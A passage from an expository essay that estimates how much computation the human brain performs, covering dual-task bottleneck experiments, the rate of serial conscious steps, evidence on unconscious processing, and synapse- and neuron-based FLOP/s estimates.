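Schumacher and colleagues anticipated a good objection from defenders of the bottleneck. The keypress took about 280 milliseconds and the spoken response about 450, so people may have chosen the key before they were ready to choose the word. In that case the two choices never competed, and a bottleneck would have caused no delay. The researchers then gave the same people the standard instructions, with the tone first and given priority. The delay came back, which shows that the keypress task could still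 produce one. This doesn't settle the cause, since both a bottleneck and a strategy would delay the keypress under those instructions.

A third experiment made the reply harder to defend. Eleven new participants had four circle positions and a scrambled set of keys, and by the end each task alone took them about 470 milliseconds. Doing both tasks together slowed five of them by an average of only 14 milliseconds, but still slowed four others by about 170. Schumacher and colleagues attribute the difference to daring and cautious ways of scheduling the tasks. But people with a larger slowdown also tended to be slower at the single tasks (the correlation was 0.81). A bottleneck would produce the same pattern, because the second task waits longer when each choice takes longer.

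Van Selst and colleagues had already trained six people for 36 sessions with the standard design. The delay fell from 353 to about 40 milliseconds and disappeared in one person. But when they prolonged individual stages, the results fitted a queue both before and after practice. Practice may therefore have made the choices faster without making them simultaneous. *Localizing practice effects in dual-task performance* supports this with a brain signal that marks the end of response choice. After five sessions, shorter choices were enough to explain the smaller delay.

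*What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?* (2006) found the opposite. People practised two tasks together, then moved to the standard design. Some interference remained in all four experiments, but there was no sign of a bottleneck, even with awkward pairings such as responding to sounds by hand.

The case for a bottleneck is therefore strong for new choices but weak for thoroughly practised ones. New choices matter more for an estimate of conscious thought, because someone planning a journey or following an argument hasn't practised each step 2,000 times. It is a reasonable first approximation to assume that conscious thought makes one choice at a time.

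### A slow program with parallel steps

Reaction times show when people respond, not what they are aware of. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, in *The human Turing machine* (2011), connect response delays to awareness through a related effect, the attentional blink. If a second target flashes up soon after the first and another image immediately covers it, people often fail to see it at all. This happens over about the same range of intervals as the refractory delay. People in refractory period experiments also don't notice how slow their second response is. They seem to be largely unaware of whatever is waiting in the queue until its turn comes.

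Zylberberg and colleagues explain how a brain full of parallel activity could produce such a queue. Their model borrows the idea of a production, a rule with a condition and an action, from earlier computer models of thought. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. Sensory neurons represent what is present, and memory neurons hold the current goal and earlier results by continuing to fire.
2. All of them feed groups of neurons that stand for competing productions. Each group accumulates evidence that its rule fits the situation, so its firing rate ramps up.
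3. The groups inhibit one another. The first to reach a threshold wins, and its activity suddenly spreads, an event that the model's designers call ignition.
4. The winner's effects reach distant parts of the brain. They can start a movement, shift attention, bring back a fading sensory trace or change what memory holds.
5. The changed memory favours different productions, and the next race begins.

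Suppose a person has to add 2 to a digit and say whether the result is larger than 5. When the digit 4 appears, the rule for adding wins the first race, and the result, 6, is held in memory. This gives the rule for comparing an advantage in the second race, which it wins, leading to the answer "larger". A great many neurons process evidence in parallel during each race, but the races run one after the other because the second needs the result of the first.

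The threshold also explains how a noisy, analogue brain can complete a long calculation without errors building up, a problem that troubled von Neumann. Each race turns a fluctuating quantity into a definite choice, which removes most of the noise before the next step.

Recordings from monkeys fit this picture. The animals traced a curve from a starting point to a coloured marker, then searched for a disc of the same colour. Neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to the image after 41 milliseconds. Their activity singled out the correct curve at 192 milliseconds and the correct disc at 435. A simulation with spiking neurons has also reproduced the refractory delay. It processed the stimuli in parallel but queued the choice of response. The full model is still a sketch and leaves open how the brain learns a sequence of productions and how it represents variables.

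They also regard strict seriality as only approximate. In the addition task, people seem to begin comparing before they finish adding. A weaker form of capacity sharing can explain this overlap if one operation dominates at any time while others make some progress in the background. The accumulators also allow overlap, because a losing group keeps part of the evidence it has gathered.

### The global workspace and ACT-R

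The model combines two older theories. According to the global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when a network of neurons with long axons makes it available to many brain systems at once. The network lies mainly in the prefrontal, parietal, temporal and cingulate cortex. Zylberberg and colleagues treat this broadcast as the ignition of a winning production. In their view, conscious thought is serial because the network can broadcast only one winning production at a time.

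The workspace theory remains in dispute. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (Yang, 2026) reports that its supporters and those of a rival, integrated information theory, published a joint test in 2025, and that both sides read the results as partial support. Yang proposes a different theory, in which conscious access translates continuous signals into discrete symbols, but it too has a massively parallel system feeding a mostly serial one. This split between parallel and serial processing could therefore be right even if the workspace theory is wrong.

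The second source is ACT-R, a computer model of human thought that psychologists have applied to tasks from algebra to air traffic control. In ACT-R, many productions can match the situation at once, but only one fires at a time, and each firing takes 50 milliseconds by default. Byrne and Anderson (2001) added modules for perception and movement. Each module, including the one for thought, is essentially serial, but the modules run in parallel with one another. This version reproduces refractory period results that EPIC had already explained. Because two models with opposite assumptions about central processing fit much of the same data, a good fit to reaction times alone does not establish a bottleneck.

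### Calculate the serial steps per second

To estimate the rate, define a step as one winning choice that changes memory or starts an action. Then find the average time from one such choice to the next, and divide one second by it. The models and experiments give these values:

| Basis | Time per step | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R, shortest possible cycle | 50 ms | 20 |
| Hybrid model, expected changes in memory | 100–250 ms | 4–10 |
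| ACT-R, average time between productions | 200 ms | 5 |
| Monkeys, from tracing to search | 243 ms | about 4 |
| Unpractised choices, from the refractory delay | about 350 ms | about 3 |

The last row uses the formula above. If both stimuli take equally long to perceive and arrive almost together, the delay equals the duration of the first choice. Van Selst and colleagues' 353-millisecond delay then implies about three choices per second.

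A good working estimate is 5 steps per second, with a range of 3 to 10. The most likely error is to treat ACT-R's 50 milliseconds per production as the average time per step, which gives 20 steps per second. Productions usually have to wait for a memory, a percept or a movement, and ACT-R's own average is 200 milliseconds. Dividing one second by a full reaction time gives too low an estimate, because perceiving and moving can overlap with the next choice. The spoken responses in Schumacher and colleagues' experiment took 445 milliseconds when performed alone, which would give only 2.2 steps per second.

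Skilled typing offers a check on the estimate of five steps per second. An advanced typist makes 10 keystrokes per second, twice that rate, which is possible if one step releases a practised sequence, such as a familiar word or part of one. At 10 bits per second, each step would account for about 2 bits.

### The 100-step argument

The computer scientists Feldman and Ballard proposed in 1982 that models of thought should use many simple connected units working in parallel instead of a conventional serial computer. The best-known argument for this approach is called the 100-step rule.

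*Computing with structured connectionist networks* gives the clearest version of the argument. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. If each neural step takes 5 milliseconds, as in the tennis example, that is enough time for only about 100 steps in sequence.

A conventional program for recognising pictures needs far more than 100 steps in a row. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, concluded that a standard serial interpreter, which fetches and carries out one instruction after another, would be many orders of magnitude too slow if built from neurons. Reading the optic nerve's million fibres one at a time, at 5 milliseconds each, would take 83 minutes. To recognise a picture in half a second, the brain has to process most of the fibres together, so the computation must use many neurons at once and few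 steps in a row.

The number of neurons also limits how much the brain can compute in parallel. Feldman points out that a brain couldn't give a separate neuron to every possible line between two points on the retina. A million inputs form about 10^12 ordered pairs, more than the brain's billions of neurons, so the neurons have to share the work efficiently.

The figure of 100 steps is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The limit is 500 if each step takes 1 millisecond, the fastest transmission across a synapse, and 50 if each takes von Neumann's 10 milliseconds. A philosophy page from the University of Hong Kong notes that the number also depends on what counts as a step, since printing a document is one click for the user but many operations for the computer. This objection matters when converting steps into operations, because a single neuron may combine thousands of inputs in one step. It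 doesn't weaken the conclusion about timing, which depends only on how soon one neuron can affect the next.

The argument also doesn't settle what kind of program the brain runs. Some of its supporters used it against the classical view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. According to Chater and Oaksford, defenders of that view replied that the limit excludes only an absurd idea of how a brain would implement such rules. The reply is sound on this point, since a system can apply symbolic rules in parallel. Both ACT-R and the hybrid model match many rules at once before selecting one.

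A conscious step of 200 milliseconds has room for about 40 neural steps in a row, and a half-second act has room for two or three conscious steps. Most of the brain's capacity for work within a conscious step must therefore come from many neurons working in parallel.

The argument is much weaker over longer periods. In ten minutes a brain has time for 120,000 neural steps in a row and, at 5 per second, about 3,000 conscious ones. That is enough for a long chain of reasoning in which each result depends on the one before. For example, someone multiplying two four-digit numbers mentally has to store partial results and return to them. A thought that lasts minutes can therefore involve both many operations in parallel and many steps in sequence. The 100-step limit still applies to each half-second, but we can't tell from it how many of the available steps the problem needs, or whether the steps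 a person can report are the only ones that contribute to the answer.

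## Find out what the brain does without awareness

People can report some of the steps they take in solving a problem. To find out whether the brain also takes steps they can't report, psychologists hide information from people or distract them from a problem, then look for an effect on their later behavior. Researchers have used such evidence to claim that people can read, do arithmetic and weigh complicated choices unconsciously. The boldest of these claims have held up poorly, and the better evidence is mostly for simple perception and quick responses.

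### Rule out awareness

In a masking experiment, a word or number called the prime appears for about 40 milliseconds, usually between two masks such as strings of random letters. People have trouble saying what the prime was. They then see a clearly visible target. If they respond faster when prime and target match, their brains must have processed the prime. *Definitely maybe* (2015), a commentary on this research, gives the short display time as the main drawback of masking. An alternative, continuous flash suppression, keeps the prime out of awareness for longer by showing it to one eye while the other sees flashing patterns.

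A second method is to study patients with brain damage, some of whom respond to objects they say they can't see. The third is distraction, in which experimenters give people all the facts of a problem but keep them too busy to think about it.

Experiments with hidden primes need two tests. The indirect test measures how the prime affects responses to the target. In the direct test, people answer a question about the prime itself, such as whether a hidden number was larger than 5. If they do no better than chance on the direct test but the indirect test shows an effect, experimenters usually conclude that they processed the prime unconsciously.

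This conclusion is wrong if participants had some awareness that the direct test was too small to detect. In *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026) simulated a group in which a quarter of the participants saw a little and chose correctly between two answers 56.4% of the time, while the others guessed, which makes the group's average 51.6%. If 20 people do 100 trials each, the standard error of a guessing group's average is 0.5/√2,000, or 1.1 percentage points, so 51.6% could easily be luck. With 50 people and 300 trials each, the standard error is 0.4 points, and the same average is clearly above chance.

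In practice, tests of awareness are often too small to detect it. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes an analysis of 67 experiments on learning in visual search, none of which had detected awareness. The pooled data showed some awareness, but the average test had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

Leaving out the participants who saw the prime creates another problem, regression to the mean. Anyone's score on a short test is partly luck, so a group chosen for low awareness scores includes people who saw the prime but answered badly. Their bad luck doesn't carry over to the indirect test, where they still show an effect. In one of Shanks's simulations, 200 participants showed an average effect of 101 milliseconds, and those who scored at or below chance for awareness still averaged 64.

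Even a sound direct test can mislead if experimenters compare it with the wrong quantity. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with birth weights. Newborn girls weigh slightly less than boys, so someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55% of the time. Yet the average weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys differ clearly, because averaging makes the same weak information look strong. A fair comparison therefore uses each reaction time to guess what kind of trial it came from, and checks whether those guesses are more accurate than the participants' own answers about the prime.

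### Blindsight

The best-known evidence for unconscious perception is blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but some can still respond to what is shown there. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues asked one such patient, DB, to guess where a light had flashed. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that DB's eye movements matched the position only weakly, but his pointing matched it very well, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical, well above chance.

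Blindsight is anatomically plausible because some visual signals bypass the primary visual cortex and reach areas that process movement and guide action (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022, *The nature of blindsight*). The main dispute is whether patients really see nothing. Some report a feeling that something is there, and some may have a faint experience that they don't count as seeing. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) first obtained the usual blindsight results with a patient called GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR's vision was conscious but severely degraded.

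Degraded vision probably doesn't explain every case. Derrien and colleagues point out that patients tend to be better at choosing between two stimuli than at saying whether one is present, even after a correction for their reluctance to say yes. Patients also report awareness in their intact field but not in their blind field when they are equally accurate in both.

A test with another patient, GY, is more relevant to thinking. GY could report the direction of an arrow in his blind field without awareness of it. When he had to give the opposite direction, such as "right" for a left-pointing arrow, he performed at chance. He could evidently use the information to respond directly, but he couldn't apply even a simple new rule to it. The result is striking, but it comes from one man whose brain had years to reorganise after an injury early in life.

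### Masked words and numbers

In 1998 Dehaene and colleagues showed 12 people a masked number followed by a visible one, and asked whether the visible number was larger or smaller than 5. Responses were about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers had the same answer. The researchers concluded that the brain can process a number's meaning without awareness.

A simpler explanation is that people learned to associate the sight of each number with a key. Damian tested this in 2001 with primes that never appeared as targets, and the effect disappeared. *Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, 2009) combined 88 conditions from 23 studies in which people sorted words or symbols into categories. The average effect size was 0.80. It was 1.08 for primes that also served as targets and 0.57 for those that didn't. Learned associations therefore explain part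 of the effect but probably not all of it.

Van den Bussche and colleagues also estimated the effect for primes with zero visibility, and still got 0.44. This is weaker evidence for unconscious processing of meaning than it seems, because the estimate depends on a line fitted to noisy visibility scores. The noise makes the line flatter, which raises the estimate at zero.

Meyen and colleagues repeated the behavioural part of the 1998 experiment with 24 people. Matching primes sped up responses by 12 milliseconds. The researchers compared a direct test, in which people identified the prime, with an indirect test, in which the prime was guessed from their reaction times. They scored both using *d*′, a measure of sensitivity that is 0 at chance and about 0.25 when 55% of answers are right. The direct test scored 0.26 and the indirect test 0.25, so the reaction times contained no more information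 about the prime than people could report. Meyen and colleagues also reanalysed 15 influential studies and found hardly any in which the indirect test did better.

Brain-scan studies have the same problem. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Streicher, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 80 conditions from 16 studies. Only eight conditions gave evidence that brain activity contained more information about a stimulus than people's answers did.

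These reanalyses show that most of the data can't rule out that people saw the primes, though they don't prove that people did. The evidence that unseen primes affect simple responses is somewhat better. *Unconscious response priming during continuous flash suppression* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2018) used arrows as primes and asked people about them after every trial. On trials where people reported no awareness of the arrow, they named its direction no better than chance, yet it still affected their response to the target. Using two checks on awareness makes regression to the mean less of a worry, though the researchers still selected trials after the fact.

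*Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (Yaron, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 null results from eight studies and found no larger effects hidden by averaging people who sped up with people who slowed down. It used tests that detect effects in either direction.

### Solving a problem after a break

Many people remember a solution coming to them after they stopped working on a problem. Psychologists call a break like this incubation. They test whether it helps by giving one group a break, having another work continuously, and comparing how many people in each group find a solution.

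*Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 studies and found that, on average, taking a break from a problem helps people solve it. Breaks helped more on tasks that call for many different ideas than on verbal or visual puzzles that depend on a single insight. They also helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand.

There is thus better evidence that breaks help than that the brain solves the problem unconsciously during them. People may return rested, may have forgotten a wrong approach that was blocking them, or may have thought briefly about the problem during the break. Many experimenters find that an undemanding activity during the break helps more than a demanding one, although some find the opposite. If a separate unconscious process solved the problem, the difficulty of the activity should matter little. Brief conscious thoughts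 about the problem would explain the difference more easily, because an undemanding activity leaves time for them.

### Subliminal arithmetic

In 2012 Sklar and colleagues reported that people can do arithmetic on numbers they don't see. They used continuous flash suppression to hide problems such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" and then had people read a visible digit aloud. People read the digit faster when it was the right answer, but only for subtraction. Such a result would matter a great deal here because the second subtraction needs the result of the first, so the brain would be doing serial computation without awareness.

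Shanks reanalysed one of the experiments. Of its 42 participants, 34 scored above chance when asked whether the first hidden digit was odd or even, and the average score was 65%. Sklar and colleagues had excluded 25 people as aware and found an effect in the other 17. But 10 of those 17 had also scored above chance, by margins too small to be individually significant. The eight people in the whole sample who scored at or below chance showed no reliable effect.

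Regression to the mean can only just account for the result. The correlation between awareness and priming was 0.198, and the 17 people scored 0.785 standard deviations below the mean for awareness. Their priming should therefore have been 0.198 × 0.785, or 0.155 standard deviations, below the mean. It was 0.181 above, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.163 to 0.525, which barely includes the predicted −0.155. Shanks calls the finding "a statistical inevitability", which seems too strong. The data are compatible with either the presence or the absence of unconscious arithmetic.

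Yaron and colleagues list unconscious arithmetic among several reports of complex unconscious processing and note that many of the original results failed to replicate in new samples. However, *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) cites other experiments in which people seemed to combine two subliminal numbers. For now, the evidence for subliminal arithmetic is too uncertain to use in an estimate of what the brain does unconsciously.

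### "Unconscious thought" about complex choices

In his theory of unconscious thought, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis proposed that the unconscious mind has a much larger capacity than the conscious one, so people should make complicated choices better after a distraction than after careful thought. In six experiments that proponents presented as support, 62% of distracted participants chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who deliberated.

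*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 399 students under the conditions that proponents considered best. Students read 12 facts about each of four cars or apartments, 48 in all, with 2.5 seconds per fact. The best option had nine good features, two others had six and the worst had three. Every student made one choice after deliberating and another after being distracted by word puzzles for three minutes. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% after distraction, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data were nearly eight times as likely if distraction has no effect as if it has the effect that the earlier experiments suggested.

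Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 published comparisons, including their own. Only 12 significantly favoured distraction, most of them from small studies, while four favoured deliberation and 45 showed no significant difference. The average advantage of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations. Researchers are less likely to publish null results, and correcting for these missing studies reduced the advantage to 0.018. Such corrections are rough, but this one is consistent with the result of the large experiment.

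Later and related work is mixed at best. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) found no significant benefit for medical decisions. *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* (Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt, 2021) reports three experiments with 822 people in total, in which distraction helped in the first two but not the third. *Not Merely Experiential* (2017), however, reports a benefit even for a logic problem.

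A reliable benefit from distraction still wouldn't show that anyone had thought unconsciously. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, which suggests that they had largely made up their minds while reading. If so, the distracted students had also largely decided before the distraction began.

### Do people experience more than they can report?

All of these experiments measure awareness by a person's answers. The philosopher Ned Block argues that this misses part of consciousness. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which is information a person can use for reasoning and report. In his view, people experience more than they can access, so experience "overflows" what they can report.

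The main evidence comes from memory experiments. Landman and colleagues briefly showed people eight rectangles, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again, and asked whether a particular one had changed. People could keep track of about four rectangles if a marker showed which one only when the second set appeared, but most of them if the marker appeared during the blank interval. Since they didn't know in advance which rectangle they would need, they must have retained information about more than four. Block concludes that they had experienced all of them in detail.

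Critics accept the memory result but not the conclusion. The brain might store the details unconsciously until the marker brings one of them into awareness. People might also experience only a rough impression of most of the rectangles, much as readers think the whole page looks sharp. The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further and holds that seeming to see pink is just judging that something is pink. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) sides partly with Block. It treats the judgement as necessary but not sufficient for the experience, and contrasts fast, parallel perception with the slow, serial reconstruction of it in thought.

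I doubt experiments like Landman's can settle this. They show that the brain briefly holds more than a person can report, but the evidence that people experienced the extra detail is what they say about it.

The dispute determines whether "conscious" and "serial" refer to the same process. If Block is right, part of the parallel process is also conscious, and only access to it is serial. If the critics are right, the two terms refer to largely the same process. An estimate of the conscious stream doesn't depend on who is right, because the stream includes only what a person can report, but calling everything outside the stream unconscious would assume that the critics are right. The number of operations the brain performs is the same either way.

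### What seems to need the stream

The brain may do a lot of work that people can't report, even though experiments have failed to find unconscious arithmetic or reading. A number hidden after 40 milliseconds leaves a much weaker signal than one on a page. People who read a visible sentence are aware of the words and usually of their meaning, but they can't report how they got from the shapes of the letters to either. They also can't report how they recognise a face or find a word while speaking.

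The case for parallel processing outside the stream is therefore strongest for perception, guidance of the eyes and hands, practised responses, and the control of posture and balance. The evidence comes from blindsight, arrow priming, and the timing and dual-task experiments, in which people could search a display while choosing a response to something else. Much of what people call thinking depends on these processes. For example, a chess player has to recognise a position before considering a move.

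There is no comparably good evidence that people can carry out, without awareness, a series of new steps in which each uses the result of the one before. GY couldn't reverse the meaning of an arrow he didn't see. The experiments on hidden subtraction and distracted choice would have been the best evidence for longer sequences, but neither result is reliable. People also make unpractised choices one at a time, even when they see everything clearly. The brain may still sometimes chain new steps unconsciously, because an experiment can easily miss a small effect. Until someone demonstrates this, an estimate should assign the ordering of new steps to the conscious stream and most of the processing within each step to the parallel process.

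## Count operations from neurons and synapses

The conscious stream leaves out most of the brain's work, so nobody can tell from behaviour alone how much computation a brain performs. The usual alternative, which Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, is to count the brain's parts, estimate how often they act, and decide how many computer operations it takes to reproduce each action. The arithmetic is simple, but reasonable choices of inputs can produce estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000.

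### The procedure

1. Estimate the number of synapses, *S*.
2. Estimate the average firing rate, *r*, in spikes per second. *S* × *r* is the number of synaptic events per second.
3. Decide how many operations, *k*, a computer needs for one synaptic event, including any learning.
4. Choose a model of how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes, and find *c*, the number of operations per second it takes to run the model for one neuron.
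5. With *N* neurons, the total in FLOP/s is *S* × *r* × *k* + *N* × *c*.

The second term matters because neurons require roughly as many updates in total as synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least 1,000 to one, but each needs an update only when a spike arrives, about once per second or less. A computer typically updates a neuron's state 1,000 times per second or more.

In the following cases, the low and high inputs are close to Carlsmith's, and the middle ones lie near the geometric mean.

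| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Operations per synaptic event | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **All synapses, FLOP/s** | 10^13 | 9 × 10^14 | 10^17 |
| Operations per neuron per second | 100 | 13,000 | 1.2 million |
| **All 86 billion neurons, FLOP/s** | 9 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 10^17 |
| **Total, FLOP/s** | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^17 |

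The total depends most on the choice of neuron model. When one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values, the total changes by a factor of more than 100 for the neuron model, 8 for the operations per event, and 3 each for the number of synapses and the firing rate.

How the computer updates synapses can matter even more. The table's figures are for an event-driven calculation, which updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. A time-based calculation updates every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, the synapses in the middle case would take 3 × 10^14 × 1,000 × 10, or 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,500 times the total in the table. Carlsmith considers the event-driven count sufficient because a simple synapse doesn't change between spikes. Some large simulations already update neurons at every time step but synapses only when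 spikes arrive.

### How many synapses there are

Carlsmith uses the usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The narrower estimates he cites include 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, from the research group AI Impacts, and 10^15, from the neuroscientist Henry Markram.

Counting by volume gives a similar result. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses a density of 7 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres for the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex. Multiplying these gives 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. At the density of the mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, the same volume would hold only 7 × 10^13. Differences in brain region, person or counting method could explain the gap. A reasonable middle value for the whole brain is 3 × 10^14 synapses, with an error of perhaps a factor of three in either direction.

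### How often neurons fire

Lennie estimated the average firing rate from the energy available to pay for spikes. Cells run on a fuel molecule called ATP, which they make from glucose. The calculation has five steps:

1. Brain scans show that the cortex uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose, 475 grams of neocortex produce 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute.
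2. About half of this, 1.7 × 10^21, powers the pumps that maintain the voltage across cell membranes.
3. Cells at rest already need 1.3 × 10^21 for their pumps, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.
4. After each spike, the pumps use 2.2 × 10^9 molecules to restore the balance, mostly because the spike sets off currents at thousands of synapses.
5. Dividing 3.9 × 10^20 by the cost of a spike, by 1.9 × 10^10 neurons and by 60 seconds gives 0.16 spikes per second per neuron.

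The third step is the most sensitive to error, because it subtracts one large number from another to get a small one. If the pumps use 60% of the energy instead of 50%, the rate rises to 0.30 spikes per second, and if they use 40%, it falls to 0.02. The highest published figure for glucose gives 0.51. When Lennie set several inputs at once to values that favour a high rate, the result was only 0.94. An average of 100 spikes per second would take 79 times the cortex's normal energy use.

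An average of 0.16 spikes per second is far below what electrodes record, but individual neurons can fire much faster than the average. One neuron in 312 could fire at 50 spikes per second if the rest stayed silent. Busy regions can also exceed the average. Visual cortex uses about 50% more glucose when a person looks at a rich, flickering image, which would supply enough energy for 0.8 spikes per second. AI Impacts cautiously concludes from Lennie's figures that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second.

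The argument covers only the neocortex, so applying it to the whole brain is an extrapolation. Strictly, *r* should be an average over synapses rather than neurons. If neurons with many outgoing connections fire more often than others, multiplying the number of synapses by the average neuron's firing rate underestimates the number of synaptic events.

### Operations per synaptic event

In the simplest model, a synaptic event takes one operation, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks use a multiplication and an addition, because their units send graded values that have to be scaled by the weight. A spike is either present or absent, so it needs no multiplication. Carlsmith points out that a graded value resembles a firing rate, which takes several spikes to convey, so two operations per spike would probably be too many.

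The operation needn't be very precise either. Estimates of the precision of synapses and membrane voltages range from less than 1 bit to about 7 bits, while a standard FLOP uses 32. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough. Chips perform low-precision operations faster, so comparing the result with a computer's speed requires knowing the precision of both.

In a real synapse, a spike opens channels that take time to close, so its effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for this time course, one for multiplying by the weight, and at least 10 for learning, for a total of about 50 per event.

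The cost of learning depends on the rule:

- Hebbian rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. They take perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update.
- Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the cost of running the network.
- A model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't quickly overwrite old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively puts its cost at 2 to 30 times that of a synapse with a single variable.

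Growing new connections should add almost nothing to the operation count. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, disappear over two weeks, and a similar number form. At the 5% rate, a brain with 10^15 synapses would replace about 4 × 10^7 of them per second, compared with at least 10^14 synaptic events per second.

Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 operations per event should cover both transmission and learning. The upper figure is a safety margin rather than a measured limit, because nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he consulted, suggested that learning may also adjust ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. If so, a count based on synaptic events would be too low.

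### The cost of running a neuron

A basic threshold rule, applied every 10 milliseconds, takes 100 operations per second. A two-equation model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many known firing patterns with 13,000 operations per second (13 per millisecond). The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes how ion channels open and close, takes 1.2 million operations per second (120 per tenth of a millisecond). These are the low, middle and high cases in the table.

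Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, partly because simpler models predict real spikes fairly well. In one review, these simpler models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. However, the experimenters had injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites.

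Dendrites may do much of the computation in a neuron, because inputs on the same branch can interact before they reach the cell body. Dario Amodei, then one of Carlsmith's technical advisers, argued that the shape of the dendritic tree limits how many operations this adds. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear step that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results, the total is only 1,120. The tree can't have more nonlinear steps than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

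This limit applies to a calculation that updates every input at every time step. In an event-driven count, synapses need so few operations that the branches can account for most of the total. A hundred branches updated every millisecond add 1.1 million operations per second, about as many as a Hodgkin-Huxley model needs.

### A deep network to imitate one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) make the best-known case for a much higher count. They asked how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with its full dendritic tree and a dozen kinds of ion channel. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the tree and recorded the model's voltage and output spikes. Then they trained networks to predict both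 from the input alone, at millisecond resolution.

As a check, they first imitated a simple neuron model that only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, which took a network with just one hidden unit. For the detailed model, only a network with seven layers of 128 channels each gave a good fit. When compared on a random millisecond with a spike and one without, this network gave the one with the spike a higher spike probability 99.1% of the time. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' own institute, equates one cortical neuron with about 600 to 900 simple units in an artificial network.

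Beniaguev and colleagues traced most of the complexity to NMDA receptors, channels that respond to local voltage as well as to incoming signals. These receptors let neighbouring synapses affect each other over tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed the receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had before.

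Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network requires. For each simulated millisecond, the first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, using 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps. The other six layers use 3.4 million. At two operations per step, one neuron requires about 2 × 10^10 operations per second, and 100 billion neurons require 2 × 10^21, or 10,000 times the high case.

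There are several reasons to think this is too high. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because a smaller network might do as well and their training might not have found it. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) presents a smaller model that accurately predicts the same data with 8,104 parameters. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the model needs about 1.6 × 10^7 operations per second, roughly a thousandth as many as the deep network.

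Multiplying by the number of neurons in the whole brain also overestimates the computation required, because most of them are tiny cells in the cerebellum. For the 16 billion neurons of the cortex, the deep network would need 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s and the smaller model 3 × 10^17, which is close to the high case. These figures could be too low for humans, whose cortical neurons have much longer dendrites than a rat's. They also exclude learning.

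The networks had to reproduce individual spikes to the millisecond, which may be a stricter standard of accuracy than the brain itself meets, since real synapses often fail to transmit a spike at all. If a task depends only on average firing rates, a model that needs much less computation could perform it.

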